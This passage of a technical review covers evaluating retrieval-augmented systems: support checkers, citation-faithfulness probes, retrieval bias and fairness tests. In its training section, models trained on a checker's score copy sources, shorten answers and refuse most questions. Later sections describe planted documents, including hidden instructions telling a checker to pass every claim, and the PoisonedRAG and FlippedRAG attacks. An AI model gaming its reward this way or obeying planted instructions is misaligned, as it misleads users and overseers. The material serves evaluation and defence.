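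To save labour, the track checked only the first citation for each sentence. A sentence supported only by its second citation would have counted as unsupported, which may have lowered all the scores. The 2025 track kept the support check but used longer questions with several parts, which are closer to the work of research agents (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*).

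### Correcting a rate for the checker's errors

High agreement between a checker and people can hide many missed errors. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, compared a language-model judge with human annotators on 500 written chains of reasoning. On whether the cited documents supported the reasoning, the judge and the annotators agreed in 91.6% of cases. But most of the chains were sound, and a judge that passed all of them would have agreed with the annotators in 78.4% of cases. The counts are more informative:

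| | Judge passed | Judge flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators found support | 375 | 17 |
| Annotators found no support | 25 | 83 |

The judge caught 83 of the 108 unsupported chains, or 77%, and wrongly flagged 17 of the 392 supported ones, or 4%. It flagged 100 chains in total, close to the actual 108, because the 17 wrong flags largely offset the 25 unsupported chains it missed.

They won't cancel out in general. Let t be the true share of unsupported claims, c the share of them that the checker catches, and w the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags. The share that it flags overall, m, is

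m = c × t + w × (1 − t)

which gives

t = (m − w) / (c − w)

Suppose a checker catches 85% of unsupported claims, wrongly flags 10% of supported ones and flags 16% of all claims. The true rate is

t = (0.16 − 0.10) / (0.85 − 0.10) = 0.08

or 8%, half of what the checker reported. Among 1,000 claims, 80 are unsupported, of which the checker flags 68 and misses 12. It also flags 92 of the 920 supported claims. Only 68 of the 160 flags, or 43%, are right. This checker's balanced accuracy would be 87.5%, higher than the average of any judge that *MiniCheck* compares.

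The formula is very sensitive to the wrong-flag rate. If w were 14% instead of 10%, the same measurement would imply a true rate of less than 3%. Both error rates therefore have to be measured on the system under test. Rates measured on RAGTruth may not apply to the handbook assistant, whose documents and mistakes are different.

ARES, a framework for evaluating RAG systems, avoids borrowing error rates by using a small human-labelled sample from the system under test, in a method called prediction-powered inference. The checker judges all the answers, people judge a random sample of them, and the difference on the sample corrects the total:

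corrected rate = share flagged in the full set + (share people found unsupported in the sample − share flagged in the sample)

Suppose the checker flags 16% of 10,000 claims as unsupported. People label 300 of those 10,000 claims and find 24 (8%) unsupported, while the checker flags 48 (16%) of the same 300. The corrected estimate of the unsupported rate is 0.16 + (0.08 − 0.16) = 0.08, or 8%.

If the checker's 48 flags on the sample include 20 of the 24 unsupported claims, the estimate has a margin of error of nearly four percentage points in each direction. The 300 human labels alone would also give 8%, with a margin of about three points, so this checker makes the estimate less precise. It made 32 mistakes on the sample (28 wrong flags and four misses), more than the number of unsupported claims. A better checker with six wrong flags and two misses would cut the margin to about two points.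 When errors in the answers are rare, a checker has to be very accurate to improve the estimate from a modest human sample.

### Training a system against a checker

A developer may want to use a checker's score as a training target. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the reward is the share of sentences that the checker accepts, the model should learn to stay closer to its sources.

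Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, found that it learned to copy them instead. A sentence taken word for word from a passage is almost certain to pass. Under the checker used for training, the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself were unsupported 3.7 times as often as the ones it copied. The reward can be written as

R = s_own + p × (s_copied − s_own)

Here p is the share of sentences the model copies, and s_own and s_copied are the shares of its own and its copied sentences that the checker accepts. Suppose s_own is 90% and s_copied is 98%. If the model copies 70% of its sentences instead of 40%, its reward rises from 93.2% to 95.6%, although the sentences it writes itself are no more reliable than before.

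The table shows the results when the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B this way and tested it on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need long answers. They also tried two standard remedies, a penalty for drifting from the original model and a penalty for copying.

| Training | Checker's score | Text copied | Words per answer | Refusals | Expected short answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
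| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Checker's score alone | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0% | 27.6% |
| With a penalty for drift | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

The checker's score rose each time, even as the answers became shorter and less informative, so an operator who watched only the score would have seen an improvement. Penalizing copying stopped it, but the trained model refused nearly two-thirds of the questions, and many of its remaining sentences added no information beyond the question.

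Pham and colleagues' own method gives a sentence credit only if the model didn't copy it and the passages support it, but the question alone doesn't support it. The method scores each sentence separately, so a copied sentence gets no credit for being part of a good answer. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the median error rate of sentences the model didn't copy fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%.

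The researchers measured that fall with a different language model from the one used in training, and also had people check part of the result. For Llama 3.1 8B on 250 everyday questions, the annotators found 33.2% of sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after, a relative drop of 25%. The automatic judge had found a relative drop of 38% for the same model and dataset, though the sets of sentences may have differed. The trained models also refused less often when the passages didn't contain the answer, which is a drawback where a refusal would have been right.

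Liu, Zhang and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with CRAFT, a training method for questions that require facts from several documents. The model writes a plan, lists the documents it will use, reasons step by step and gives an answer. Training rewards the right format, the right documents, the right answer, and reasoning that a language-model judge rates as consistent and supported. In a seven-billion-parameter model, the share of exact answers on MuSiQue, the hardest of three test sets, rose from 35.8% to 53.1%, and the share of faithful reasoning rose from 58.5% to 83.9%.

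Little of this gain came from the judge's reward. When the researchers removed it and kept the others, the model still reached 51.5% and 82.0%. Averaged over all the variants they tested, the judge's reward added less than two points to each measure. The result shows that a faithfulness reward can be harmless when combined with others, but it's weak evidence that such a reward makes answers much more faithful.

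The same judge model supplied both the training reward and the main faithfulness score, so training could have raised the score without making the system more faithful. The human check described above makes this less likely, because the judge passed 80.0% of the 500 chains from the trained model and the annotators passed 78.4%, but that check covered only one of the three test sets.

The two studies can both be right because they used different rewards. CRAFT's questions have known answers, so a short or empty reply loses credit for correctness. Pham and colleagues trained on open questions using the checker's score, which did not require answers to be useful. Developers who tune a prompt or choose a model by a faithfulness score also select for whatever raises that score, including the same shortcuts. They can watch for these by recording answer length, copying and refusals, and by keeping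 a second checker that is not used for tuning.

### Blocking answers in live use

Before release, an operator wants to know the overall rate of unsupported claims, and a labelled sample can be used to correct the checker's estimate of that rate. But a checker that blocks answers in live use has to classify each one, and correcting the overall rate does not identify which flags are wrong. With the checker in the example above, more than half of the blocked claims would be supported.

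Long answers make this worse, because one wrong flag is enough to hold back the whole answer. Suppose an operator accepts that the checker will wrongly block one in 20 fully supported answers, and that each answer has ten claims. If the errors are independent, the highest acceptable wrong-flag rate per claim is

1 − 0.95^(1/10) = 0.005

or 0.5%, a twentieth of the rate in the example. Raising the threshold for a flag would reduce false alarms, but the checker would then miss more unsupported claims. Marking doubtful claims and leaving them in the answer does less damage when a flag is wrong, although readers may stop paying attention if most of the marks are mistaken.

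Checking also delays the answer. Many assistants display an answer while the model is still writing it, but a system that blocks whole answers can't show anything until the last check is finished. *MiniCheck* cites biographies of 110 to 150 words that contain 26 to 41 facts. Comparing each fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks. Software can run many of them at once, and a small checker needs little compute for each, but the user still waits for the complete answer and the slowest check. When a system is tested before release, the same checks can run overnight, so testers can use a slower, more accurate judge.

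Some systems rewrite a blocked answer until it passes the check. This favors the same shortcuts as training on the checker's score, since the quickest way to pass may be to copy a passage or remove most of the content. Tests should compare the final answers with the first drafts and measure how much correct information the rewriting removed.

### Checking answers drawn from planted documents

Even an accurate support checker passes a false claim if a planted document supports it. The benchmarks described above give no error rates for this case. They use ordinary material such as web pages, news and encyclopaedia articles, and the errors in them come from the language model.

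A checker that uses a language model is also vulnerable to planted documents, because it reads the same passages as the generator. A hidden instruction in one of these documents could tell the checker to report every claim as supported. It could also cause a false alarm that makes a blocking system withhold a correct answer, which would resemble the jamming attack. A small checker that outputs only a score doesn't follow instructions in the same way, but an attacker might still find wording that raises the score.

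A tester could measure these effects by saving the answers from an attack trial and running the checker on them. One set of answers would come from documents with only a false claim, and another from the same documents with an added instruction to the checker. The first set would show how many false answers pass because the planted text supports them. Any difference in results between the two sets would show how far the attacker can influence the checker. The tester should also include true answers whose retrieved passages contain a planted one, to find out whether the checker blocks them.

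## Experiments on whether the model used the source it cites

Support checks can't show whether a model used the source it cites or already knew the answer, so researchers change what the model reads and ask the question again. A tester could change what the handbook assistant reads in three ways.

| Change to the retrieved text | If the model relies on the handbook | If the model answers from memory |
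|---|---|---|
| Edit the rule from "five" to "seven" | It answers seven | It still answers five |
| Remove the rule | It finds no limit | It still answers five |
| Plant the words "five unused holiday days" in the chunk on expense claims | It still cites the rule | It may cite the chunk on expenses |

Editing the rule and removing it can lead to different conclusions about whether the model used the source. For example, a model might answer seven when the rule is changed from five to seven, but still answer five when the rule is removed, because it follows the text when it has some and otherwise answers from memory. When the original text and its memory agreed, the answer could have come from either.

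### The planting probe

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, the published version of their 2024 preprint, used planting. They tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. The test had four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved documents. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it answers "Carl Weathers" and cites documents 1 and 2.
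2. The researchers copy the cited words into a document that the model didn't cite for them. Here they add "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered document among the others.
4. If the same statement reappears, the researchers check whether the model now cites the altered document for it.

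In this case, the model cited the Nixon passage alongside the two original documents. The table gives the results for 1,444 questions from Natural Questions. The last column leaves out attempts in which the statement didn't reappear.

| Document that received the words | Attempts | Statement reappeared | Altered document cited | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random document | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
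| Retrieved document that the model rated relevant but didn't cite | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Document that the model cited for another statement | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, in their causal sense of the word. That overstates the result, because 57% is the rate at which the model cited documents that the researchers had altered, not the share of its ordinary citations that were unfaithful. Counting every attempt, the rate is 273 out of 702, or 39%. Command R+ cited about three documents per statement on average, so it could add the altered one without dropping those it had used. The model had already given the same answer without the Nixon passage, so it can't have needed that passage, but this doesn't show that it ignored documents 1 and 2.

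The probe assumes that the altered documents don't contain the answer. To check this, the researchers gave the model only the altered document. It reproduced the statement in 14–21% of cases, compared with roughly 30–40% when given documents it had originally cited, so most of the altered documents were poor evidence. A run with no documents would have shown how many of these answers the model could produce without a source.

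### A reproduction with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the altered passage only by dropping its original citation. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead.

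The original study lacked a control, which is a run on the same passages without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan added one and subtracted its result:

effect of the planted words = share citing the passage with the words − share citing it without them

The subtraction removes cases in which the model would have cited the passage anyway. How much this changes the estimate depends on where the words go:

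- In a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited, the control is zero. Deleting the planted words restores the original prompt, and a model set to choose the most probable token each time will repeat its original answer. The estimate stays the same.
- In a passage taken from another question, the swap itself might attract a citation. It did so in only 17 of 7,625 control cases, or 0.2%.
- In a passage that the model had cited for a different sentence, the control is 100% if the count includes citations anywhere in the answer. The raw rates of 79–90% then measure only how the researchers chose the passage. Counting citations for the sentence in question, the effect is 11–20 percentage points.

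The control therefore doesn't overturn the original finding. Wallat and colleagues describe counting citations for the same statement, so the looser count's flaw doesn't affect their 55%. The reproduction's lower rates are probably due more to the one-citation limit, the different model, and counting every attempt whether or not the planted words reappeared.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The table shows how often each model cited a previously uncited passage after the researchers planted words in it.

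| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (questions with many answers) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

On the first three sets, which draw on Wikipedia, the original model followed the planted words for 145 of 1,123 sentences, or 13%. The rates were much lower on RAGTruth, which uses other web text and has longer answers, so a model's rate on one collection can't be assumed to hold on others.

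Training for correct answers did not measurably improve citations. The only difference from the original model that is unlikely to be chance is R-Search's higher rate on RAGTruth, and that result weakened under other ways of planting and counting. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about seven points, so it could have missed a small improvement. Khan and Bhuyan also switched off the agents' own searches and gave every model the same five passages, which made the comparison fair but took the agents out of the setting they were trained for. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because it didn't include a model trained on the same data by other means.

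Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another reading of their results. With the planted words, the cartoon summary did contain part of the claim, so the model may have cited it because it was instructed to answer from the passages. They haven't checked a sample by hand to see how often this explanation fits. On either reading, a careful support check would reject the new citation, because a cartoon plot with four stray words doesn't establish who acted in the film. The probe directly measures how easily matching words can move a citation, and the model may still have answered from memory when the citation doesn't move.

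### Removing passages at random

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, ignore the model's own citations and estimate which parts of the text affected its answer. They remove random parts of the text, usually sentences, and measure the probability that the model would still write the same statement. After repeating this many times, they fit a simple formula to the results. With three passages, it is

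ln( p / (1 − p) ) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃

Here p is the probability of the statement, and each v is 1 if the passage is included and 0 if it is left out. Each weight w is the passage's score, and b accounts for what the model would write with no passages. The left side is the log-odds, which can take any value, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1.

Suppose the statement is "Staff can carry over five days". Passage A is the carry-over rule, B is the 25-day entitlement and C is the rule on expense claims.

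| Passages kept | Probability of the statement | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 95% | 2.94 |
| A and B | 95% | 2.94 |
| A and C | 90% | 2.20 |
| B and C | 19% | −1.45 |
| C | 10% | −2.20 |

Removing A from the full set lowers the log-odds from 2.94 to −1.45, so its weight is 4.39. Removing B when only B and C are present lowers them by 0.75, which is B's weight. Removing C changes nothing, so its weight is zero. The answer came mainly from the carry-over rule. ContextCite's scores would be slightly smaller because its fitting method, Lasso, penalises large weights. If the model had known the limit from training and the probability had stayed at 95% throughout, all three weights would be zero, even though A fully supports the statement.

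Removal tests are less reliable when passages repeat the same information. Suppose the system retrieves only the rule and a notice that repeats it, and that the probability is 90% with either or both and 10% with neither. Removing either passage alone has no effect, which would suggest that neither matters. Fitting the formula to all four combinations gives each passage a weight of 2.20, so the fit identifies both. But the formula predicts probabilities of 96% with both, 75% with one and 25% with neither, instead of 90%, 90% and 10%. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest leaving a few removals out of the fit and checking whether the formula predicts them.

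In tests on Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini, 32 random removals were enough for ContextCite to match or beat the alternatives, including scores based on the model's attention weights or on similarity of meaning. A small number is enough because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences. In tests with instructions hidden in the text, ContextCite ranked those instructions as the most influential part more than 95% of the time.

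ContextCite takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes faster approximations, such as running the removals on a smaller model, but they lose some accuracy. ContextCite also needs the model's probability for a fixed piece of text, so an outsider can't apply it to a product that returns only answers. It can also miss sources the model used indirectly. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the age follows from the first sentence, so removing the source of the birth year may barely change the probability of the second.

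### Inside one model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that produce a citation. They asked each question twice, once with a one-sentence document that answered it and once with an unrelated fact of similar form. The instructions told the model to cite the document only if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from memory without a citation.

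They then used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into the other. If copying a component's values makes the model start or stop citing, that component affects the decision. The researchers measured the model's preference for an opening bracket, which begins a citation, over a full stop:

score = (patched − unrelated) / (relevant − unrelated)

Each term is the difference between the model's scores for the bracket and the full stop. A result of 1 means the copied values fully restored the preference for citing, and 0 means they had no effect.

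No single component controlled citations. Corrupting one attention head, a unit that passes information between positions in the text, removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but restoring a single head usually recovered only 10–30%. An early step matched names in the question to names in the document. For example, the model's internal values at "Uganda" in the question depended on whether the document had mentioned the country, as in "Kampala is the capital of Uganda". Copying those values from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was worded the same in both. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among those that affected the citation most.

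Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model cites largely by matching names, perhaps in a process parallel to the one that produces the answer. This fits the planting results, but their design makes name matching hard to separate from relevance. The unrelated documents were random facts about other subjects, so a document with a matching name was nearly always relevant. A sentence about Uganda's population would test whether the model cites any document that names the country.

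Amplifying the components restored more than 90% of missing citations, and weakening them removed nine of 13 unwarranted ones. The effect was much smaller on HotpotQA, where the share of answers citing exactly the right documents rose from 0.1% to 2.4%. The study tested one small model, mostly on questions with a single document. It also didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so it hasn't shown that answering and citing are separate processes.

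### Whether source use matters

A reader who only wants to check an answer may not need these experiments. An employee who opens the cited rule and finds a limit of five days has checked the answer, however the model arrived at it. People also write down what they know and look up a reference afterwards, which doesn't make the reference any worse. Such a reader needs only what Cohen-Wang and colleagues call corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, and not contributive attribution, which finds the sources that caused the model to make it.

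Whether the model used its source matters more to someone who has to predict its next answer. If the company raises its limit to seven days, an assistant that answered from memory may still answer five. If a hospital withdraws a treatment guideline, deleting it from the corpus won't remove what the model learned about it in training. An assistant may also answer from memory when a company rule differs from common practice, even if the rule has never changed. A support check could catch these errors once they occur, but an edit or removal test can reveal the weakness beforehand.

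That argument holds even if the model could have answered "five" from memory. If it answers "seven" when the handbook is edited to say seven, it will probably handle the real change too. Editing documents is therefore a more direct test than planting words for an operator whose documents change, though the removal test is the relevant one for documents that are withdrawn.

Wallat and colleagues add that a citation encourages readers to trust an answer because they trust its source. They propose that when an answer comes from memory, systems leave out the citation or name "model memory" as the source. This would help readers who don't open the link, although the researchers note that the effect of misleading citations on trust still needs testing. Readers who do open links would find an answer harder to check if the system left out a page that supports it. The system could instead cite the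 page and label it as a reference found after the answer was written.

Knowing which passage caused an answer also helps when the answer is wrong. If the assistant misreads a rule, a search for supporting text may find nothing, while ContextCite can point to the misread sentence. After an attack, the operator needs to delete the document that changed the answer, which may not be the one the answer cites.

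If a fact is stable and the reader will check it herself, it is enough to show that the cited source supports the answer. Testing whether the model used that source adds work for little benefit. An operator who promises answers from current documents needs evidence of both support and use, because a model can rely on the right passage and still misreport it.

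## Measuring bias in what is retrieved and answered

A system can report its sources accurately and still give slanted answers, because the retriever selects which sources the generator receives. Bias here means a systematic difference, not explained by relevance, in which documents the system retrieves or how its answers treat people or views. For example, the handbook assistant shows bias if it ranks one of two equally relevant notices higher because a language model wrote it, but not if it ranks the carry-over rule above the rule on expense claims for a question about holidays, since the carry-over rule is more relevant.

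### Machine-written and human-written text

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, tested whether a text's origin affects its rank. They had Llama 2 rewrite every document in two collections, SciFact (5,183 scientific abstracts) and NQ320K (109,739 Wikipedia texts), keeping nearly the same content, and mixed the rewrites with the originals. The researchers and their colleagues then compared 50 pairs of original and rewrite from each collection, without knowing which was which. They judged the two texts equally relevant in 100% of the SciFact pairs and 98% of the NQ320K pairs.

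The researchers scored the ranking separately for each source and compared the scores:

relative difference = (H − L) / (½ × (H + L)) × 100%

For the top place in the ranking, H is the share of questions for which a relevant human-written document comes first, and L is the same share for machine-written documents. With the retriever ANCE on SciFact, H was 15.3% and L was 24.7%, which gives −47%. When a relevant document came first, it was the machine-written version 62% of the time.

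| Retriever | SciFact | NQ320K |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword-based) | +24% | +17% |
| ANCE | −47% | −27% |
| BERM | −37% | −52% |
| TAS-B | −45% | −7% |
| Contriever | −26% | −23% |

The four neural retrievers favoured machine-written text, while BM25 favoured human text. Rerankers favoured machine-written text more strongly. On SciFact, BM25's results scored +24%, where a positive score favours human text, but reordering them with two different rerankers changed the score to −42% and −67%. BM25's preference disappeared when ChatGPT wrote the rewrites. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) also describes the preferences of word-matching methods as variable.

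SciFact has only 300 test questions, so some of its figures are uncertain. Contriever's −26% comes from 93 questions against 72, a gap that could be due to chance. NQ320K has 7,830 questions, and its result for Contriever is very unlikely to be due to chance.

### Where the preference comes from

Dai and colleagues suggested that neural retrievers favour machine-written text because the retrievers resemble the language models that write it. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, dispute that the preference is inherent. All four neural retrievers in the original test had been trained on MS MARCO, a dataset in which people marked which passages were relevant to each question. Before that training, Contriever favoured human-written text on NQ320K by 18%.

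Xion and Nejdl tested four retrievers on two collections, before and after training on MS MARCO. The ranking moved towards machine-written text in five of the eight cases, though they conclude that the training consistently causes this shift. Some of the retrievers also became much worse at searching. One put a relevant document first for 46% of SciFact questions before the training and for only 10% afterwards.

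*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for the same explanation. The researchers tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine-written text in all 70 retriever-dataset combinations, although some differences were small enough to be chance. Three retrievers trained without labels did so in only 16 of 42 combinations. After the researchers trained those three on MS MARCO, they favoured machine-written text in 38 of the 42.

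It is less clear which feature of the text the retrievers respond to. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributes the preference to low perplexity, meaning that the text is more predictable, as machine-written text usually is. Huang and colleagues found that passages marked as relevant in MS MARCO also have lower perplexity than the rest, so a retriever could learn predictability as a shortcut. But across 57.6 million pairs of questions and documents, the correlation between perplexity and the retriever's score was at most 0.033 in size, so perplexity accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores. Xion and Nejdl measured how predictable each twin was to the retriever itself. On SciFact, Contriever gave the more predictable twin the higher score in only 42% of pairs before training on MS MARCO and 46% after. Length doesn't explain the preference either. The machine-written texts were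 often shorter, but the label-trained retrievers still favoured them after Huang and colleagues lengthened them.

These experiments compare original texts with machine rewrites. Adding human paraphrases would show whether retrievers favour machine-written text or any text that someone has tidied up.

The size of the effect depends on how many places the tester counts. Huang and colleagues measured each source's share of the top five, giving higher places more weight:

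share of a source = Σ wᵢ over its documents / Σ wᵢ over all five, with wᵢ = 1 / log₂(1 + i)

Here i is the place in the ranking, so the weights fall from 1 for first place to 0.39 for fifth. On SciFact, ANCE's human share minus its machine share was −0.025, a split of about 49% human to 51% machine. ANCE's relative difference in the first test was −47%, but that test counted only relevant documents in first place, while the new measure counts every document in the top five. The new measure is closer to what the generator receives if it reads five chunks, but the first test matters more if the generator relies mainly on the top chunk.

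### Short, early and repeated text

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) used the same paired design to test other features in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*. They started from Wikipedia texts in which annotators had marked the sentence that states each fact. For each feature, they wrote two versions of each of 250 documents, differing only in that feature.

| Feature | Version that scored higher |
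|---|---|
| Length | The answer sentence alone, rather than followed by the rest of the document |
| Position | The answer at the start, rather than further down |
| Repetition | Extra sentences that name the subject of the question, rather than ones that don't |
| Wording | The name as written in the question, rather than another form of it |

Most of the retrievers also gave higher scores to documents that contained the answer, but this preference was often weaker than the preferences in the table. Contriever without relevance training showed no such preference.

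The researchers report each preference as a t-statistic:

t = average difference in score / (standard deviation of the differences / √n)

On 250 questions, the retriever Dragon+ had a t-statistic of 16.6 for its preference for matching the form of a name. Because t grows with the square root of the number of questions, n, the same preference would give a t of about 33 on 1,000 questions. Dividing t by √n removes this dependence on sample size. The result is 16.6 / √250 = 1.05, so the average difference was about one standard deviation.

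Fayyaz and colleagues then combined the features in a test where retrievers chose between two documents. One repeated the subject's name and gave no answer. The other contained the answer in the middle of eight sentences from an unrelated text. All six retrievers chose the document with the answer less than 3% of the time. This test is harder than most real searches, because a handbook chunk rarely surrounds a rule with text on another subject. Also, a system that retrieves five chunks might return both documents.

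To measure the effect on answers, the researchers gave GPT-4o one document at a time. It answered 93.6% of the questions correctly with the document containing the answer, 64.8% with no document and 62.8% with the repetitive document. When they added a false answer to the repetitive document, accuracy fell to 30.8%. The retrievers ranked this poisoned version above the document containing the answer every time. The PoisonedRAG attack exploits the same weakness by putting the user's question at the start of a planted text.

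### Fairness to groups of people

Retrieval can also change how a system treats people. In *No Free Lunch*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) tested two Llama models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with document collections that contained between 0% and 100% unfair examples. In one task, the models predicted whether a student had a high or low reading score, and the unfair examples gave every girl a high score and every boy a low one. Another task used BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, including some that the accompanying text doesn't answer. For example, if the text only mentions a young and an old employee and the question asks which of them is bad with computers, the fair response is that the text doesn't say.

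The researchers found that making 20% of the examples unfair was enough to produce biased answers. This resembles an attack with planted documents more than ordinary use, since a fifth of a company's files are unlikely to state stereotypes as facts. The researchers also removed biased examples about well-known categories such as race and gender but left those about others, such as nationality. The remaining examples still made answers about race and gender less fair, so an operator can't ensure fair answers about one group by removing only the biased examples about that group.

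Retrieval made answers less fair even when the collection contained no unfair examples. Hu, Guan and colleagues attribute this to greater confidence, because the models answered "I do not know" less often when they had documents to read. Suppose a model without retrieval answers ten of 100 unanswerable questions and gives the stereotype in seven. With retrieval, it answers 40 and gives the stereotype in 28. The stereotyped share is 70% both times, but users now receive four times as many stereotyped answers. A tester should report both the share, which shows whether the model's leaning has changed, and the number, which shows how often users receive a stereotyped answer.

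Retrieval's effect on fairness may depend on model size. *The Other Side of the Coin* (2025) reports that retrieval often made answers less fair in models with up to about eight billion parameters.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?*, compared men with women, and Europeans with non-Europeans. For the gender test, they made 100 pairs of Wikipedia items for each of 48 topics, pairing an item from one group with an item from the other. The system had to choose which item was relevant to the topic, and could also answer "both" or "neither". The table gives results for Llama 3 8B with and without five retrieved documents.

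| Measure | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when only the woman's item is relevant | 48.5% | 44.2% |
| Correct when only the man's item is relevant | 47.9% | 48.0% |
| Correct when neither is relevant | 51.9% | 21.6% |
| Share for the woman's item when neither is relevant | 53.2% | 58.4% |

Retrieval made the system worse at recognising relevant items about women, but when neither item was relevant, it made the system lean further towards the one about a woman, so it didn't consistently favour one gender. The two groups' shares add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of the wrong choices. Retrieval affected accuracy more, making the system pick an irrelevant item much more often.

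The 3.8-point gap between the first two rows could be due to chance, because the 4,800 pairs in each test come from only 48 topics. The gap would be well outside the margin of error if all the pairs were independent. But if answers on the same topic had a correlation of just 0.05, the margin would be about five points, treating the two tests as separate samples. The items also describe different people and may differ in length and detail as well as gender, so the design controls for less than the twin texts of Dai and colleagues do.

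### How bias passes from the retriever to the answer

*Mitigating Bias in RAG* (2025) describes an experiment that varied the retriever's bias directly. The researchers made a family of embedding models with different degrees of gender or political bias, connected them to six language models, and measured the bias of the answers. Answer bias rose in a straight line with embedder bias:

answer bias = c + s × embedder bias

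Here c is the bias of the answers with a neutral embedder, and s is how strongly the language model responds to what it reads. All six models responded strongly to gender bias and less to political bias.

A neutral embedder therefore doesn't guarantee neutral answers. Suppose bias runs from −1 to 1, c is 0.2 and s is 0.5. The answers become neutral when the embedder's bias is −0.2 / 0.5 = −0.4, so the embedder has to be biased in the opposite direction. The researchers found that the best embedder mostly was. If s were only 0.1, the required bias would be −2, which is outside the scale, so no embedder could make the answers neutral.

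Reverse bias may balance the average answer, but each user receives documents selected because they are slanted, which is a drawback in a system that cites its sources. The correction is also specific to one language model, so an operator who changes the model would have to measure the correction again.

### A paired test for the handbook assistant

Suppose a company gives mothers and fathers the same right to request part-time work, and managers ask the assistant how to respond to such requests. A tester writes 200 questions, each in two versions that differ only in the word "mother" or "father". Since the same rules apply to both, the parent's sex can't justify a different answer.

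The system retrieves five documents for each question, or 1,000 for each version. The tester labels each document by whether it favours granting the request, without seeing which version the system retrieved it for. If 600 of the documents for mothers and 520 of those for fathers favour granting the request, the shares are 60% and 52%. The tester then labels the answers in the same way.

| | Father: approve | Father: don't approve |
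|---|---|---|
| Mother: approve | 122 | 30 |
| Mother: don't approve | 14 | 34 |

The assistant recommends approval for 152 mothers (76%) and 136 fathers (68%), a difference of eight points. Only the 44 pairs with different answers contribute to it:

difference = (30 − 14) / 200 = 0.08

standard error = √(30 + 14 − (30 − 14)² / 200) / 200 = 0.033

The margin of error is 1.96 × 0.033, or about 6.4 points, so the true difference probably lies between 1.6 and 14.4 points. If the tester treated the paired answers as two separate samples, the margin would be 8.8 points, and the difference could be due to chance.

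This calculation assumes that the 200 questions differ in more than wording. Ten rewordings of each of 20 questions would have the same weakness as the 48 topics in the study by Wu and colleagues. A tester who compares 20 pairs of groups should also expect about one difference outside the margin of error even if the system treats every group alike.

To find the cause, the tester can swap the documents, so that the generator gets the fathers' documents with the mothers' questions and the mothers' documents with the fathers' questions. The retriever is responsible if the answers change with the documents, and the generator is responsible if they change with the word in the question.

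### Deliberate slant

An attacker can produce the same pattern on purpose. The attack in *FlippedRAG* is meant to shift answers on a controversial subject towards a chosen side. The attacker can't inspect the target system, so they use a substitute retriever to find wording that raises a document's rank and then alter a few documents that already argue for that side. The documents don't need to contain instructions or false statements.

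Researchers compare the stance of the answers before and after the attack, because there is no single wrong answer to count. The attack shifted opinion in the chosen direction by 50% on average across four subject areas, and its success rate was 16.7% higher than that of earlier attacks. Such a percentage depends on the scale. Suppose a tester scores answers as 0 for opposed, 1 for neutral and 2 for in favour. An average rise of half a point could mean that half the answers moved one step, or that a quarter moved from opposed to in favour. The second result is more serious for the users affected, so a tester should report how many answers made each move.

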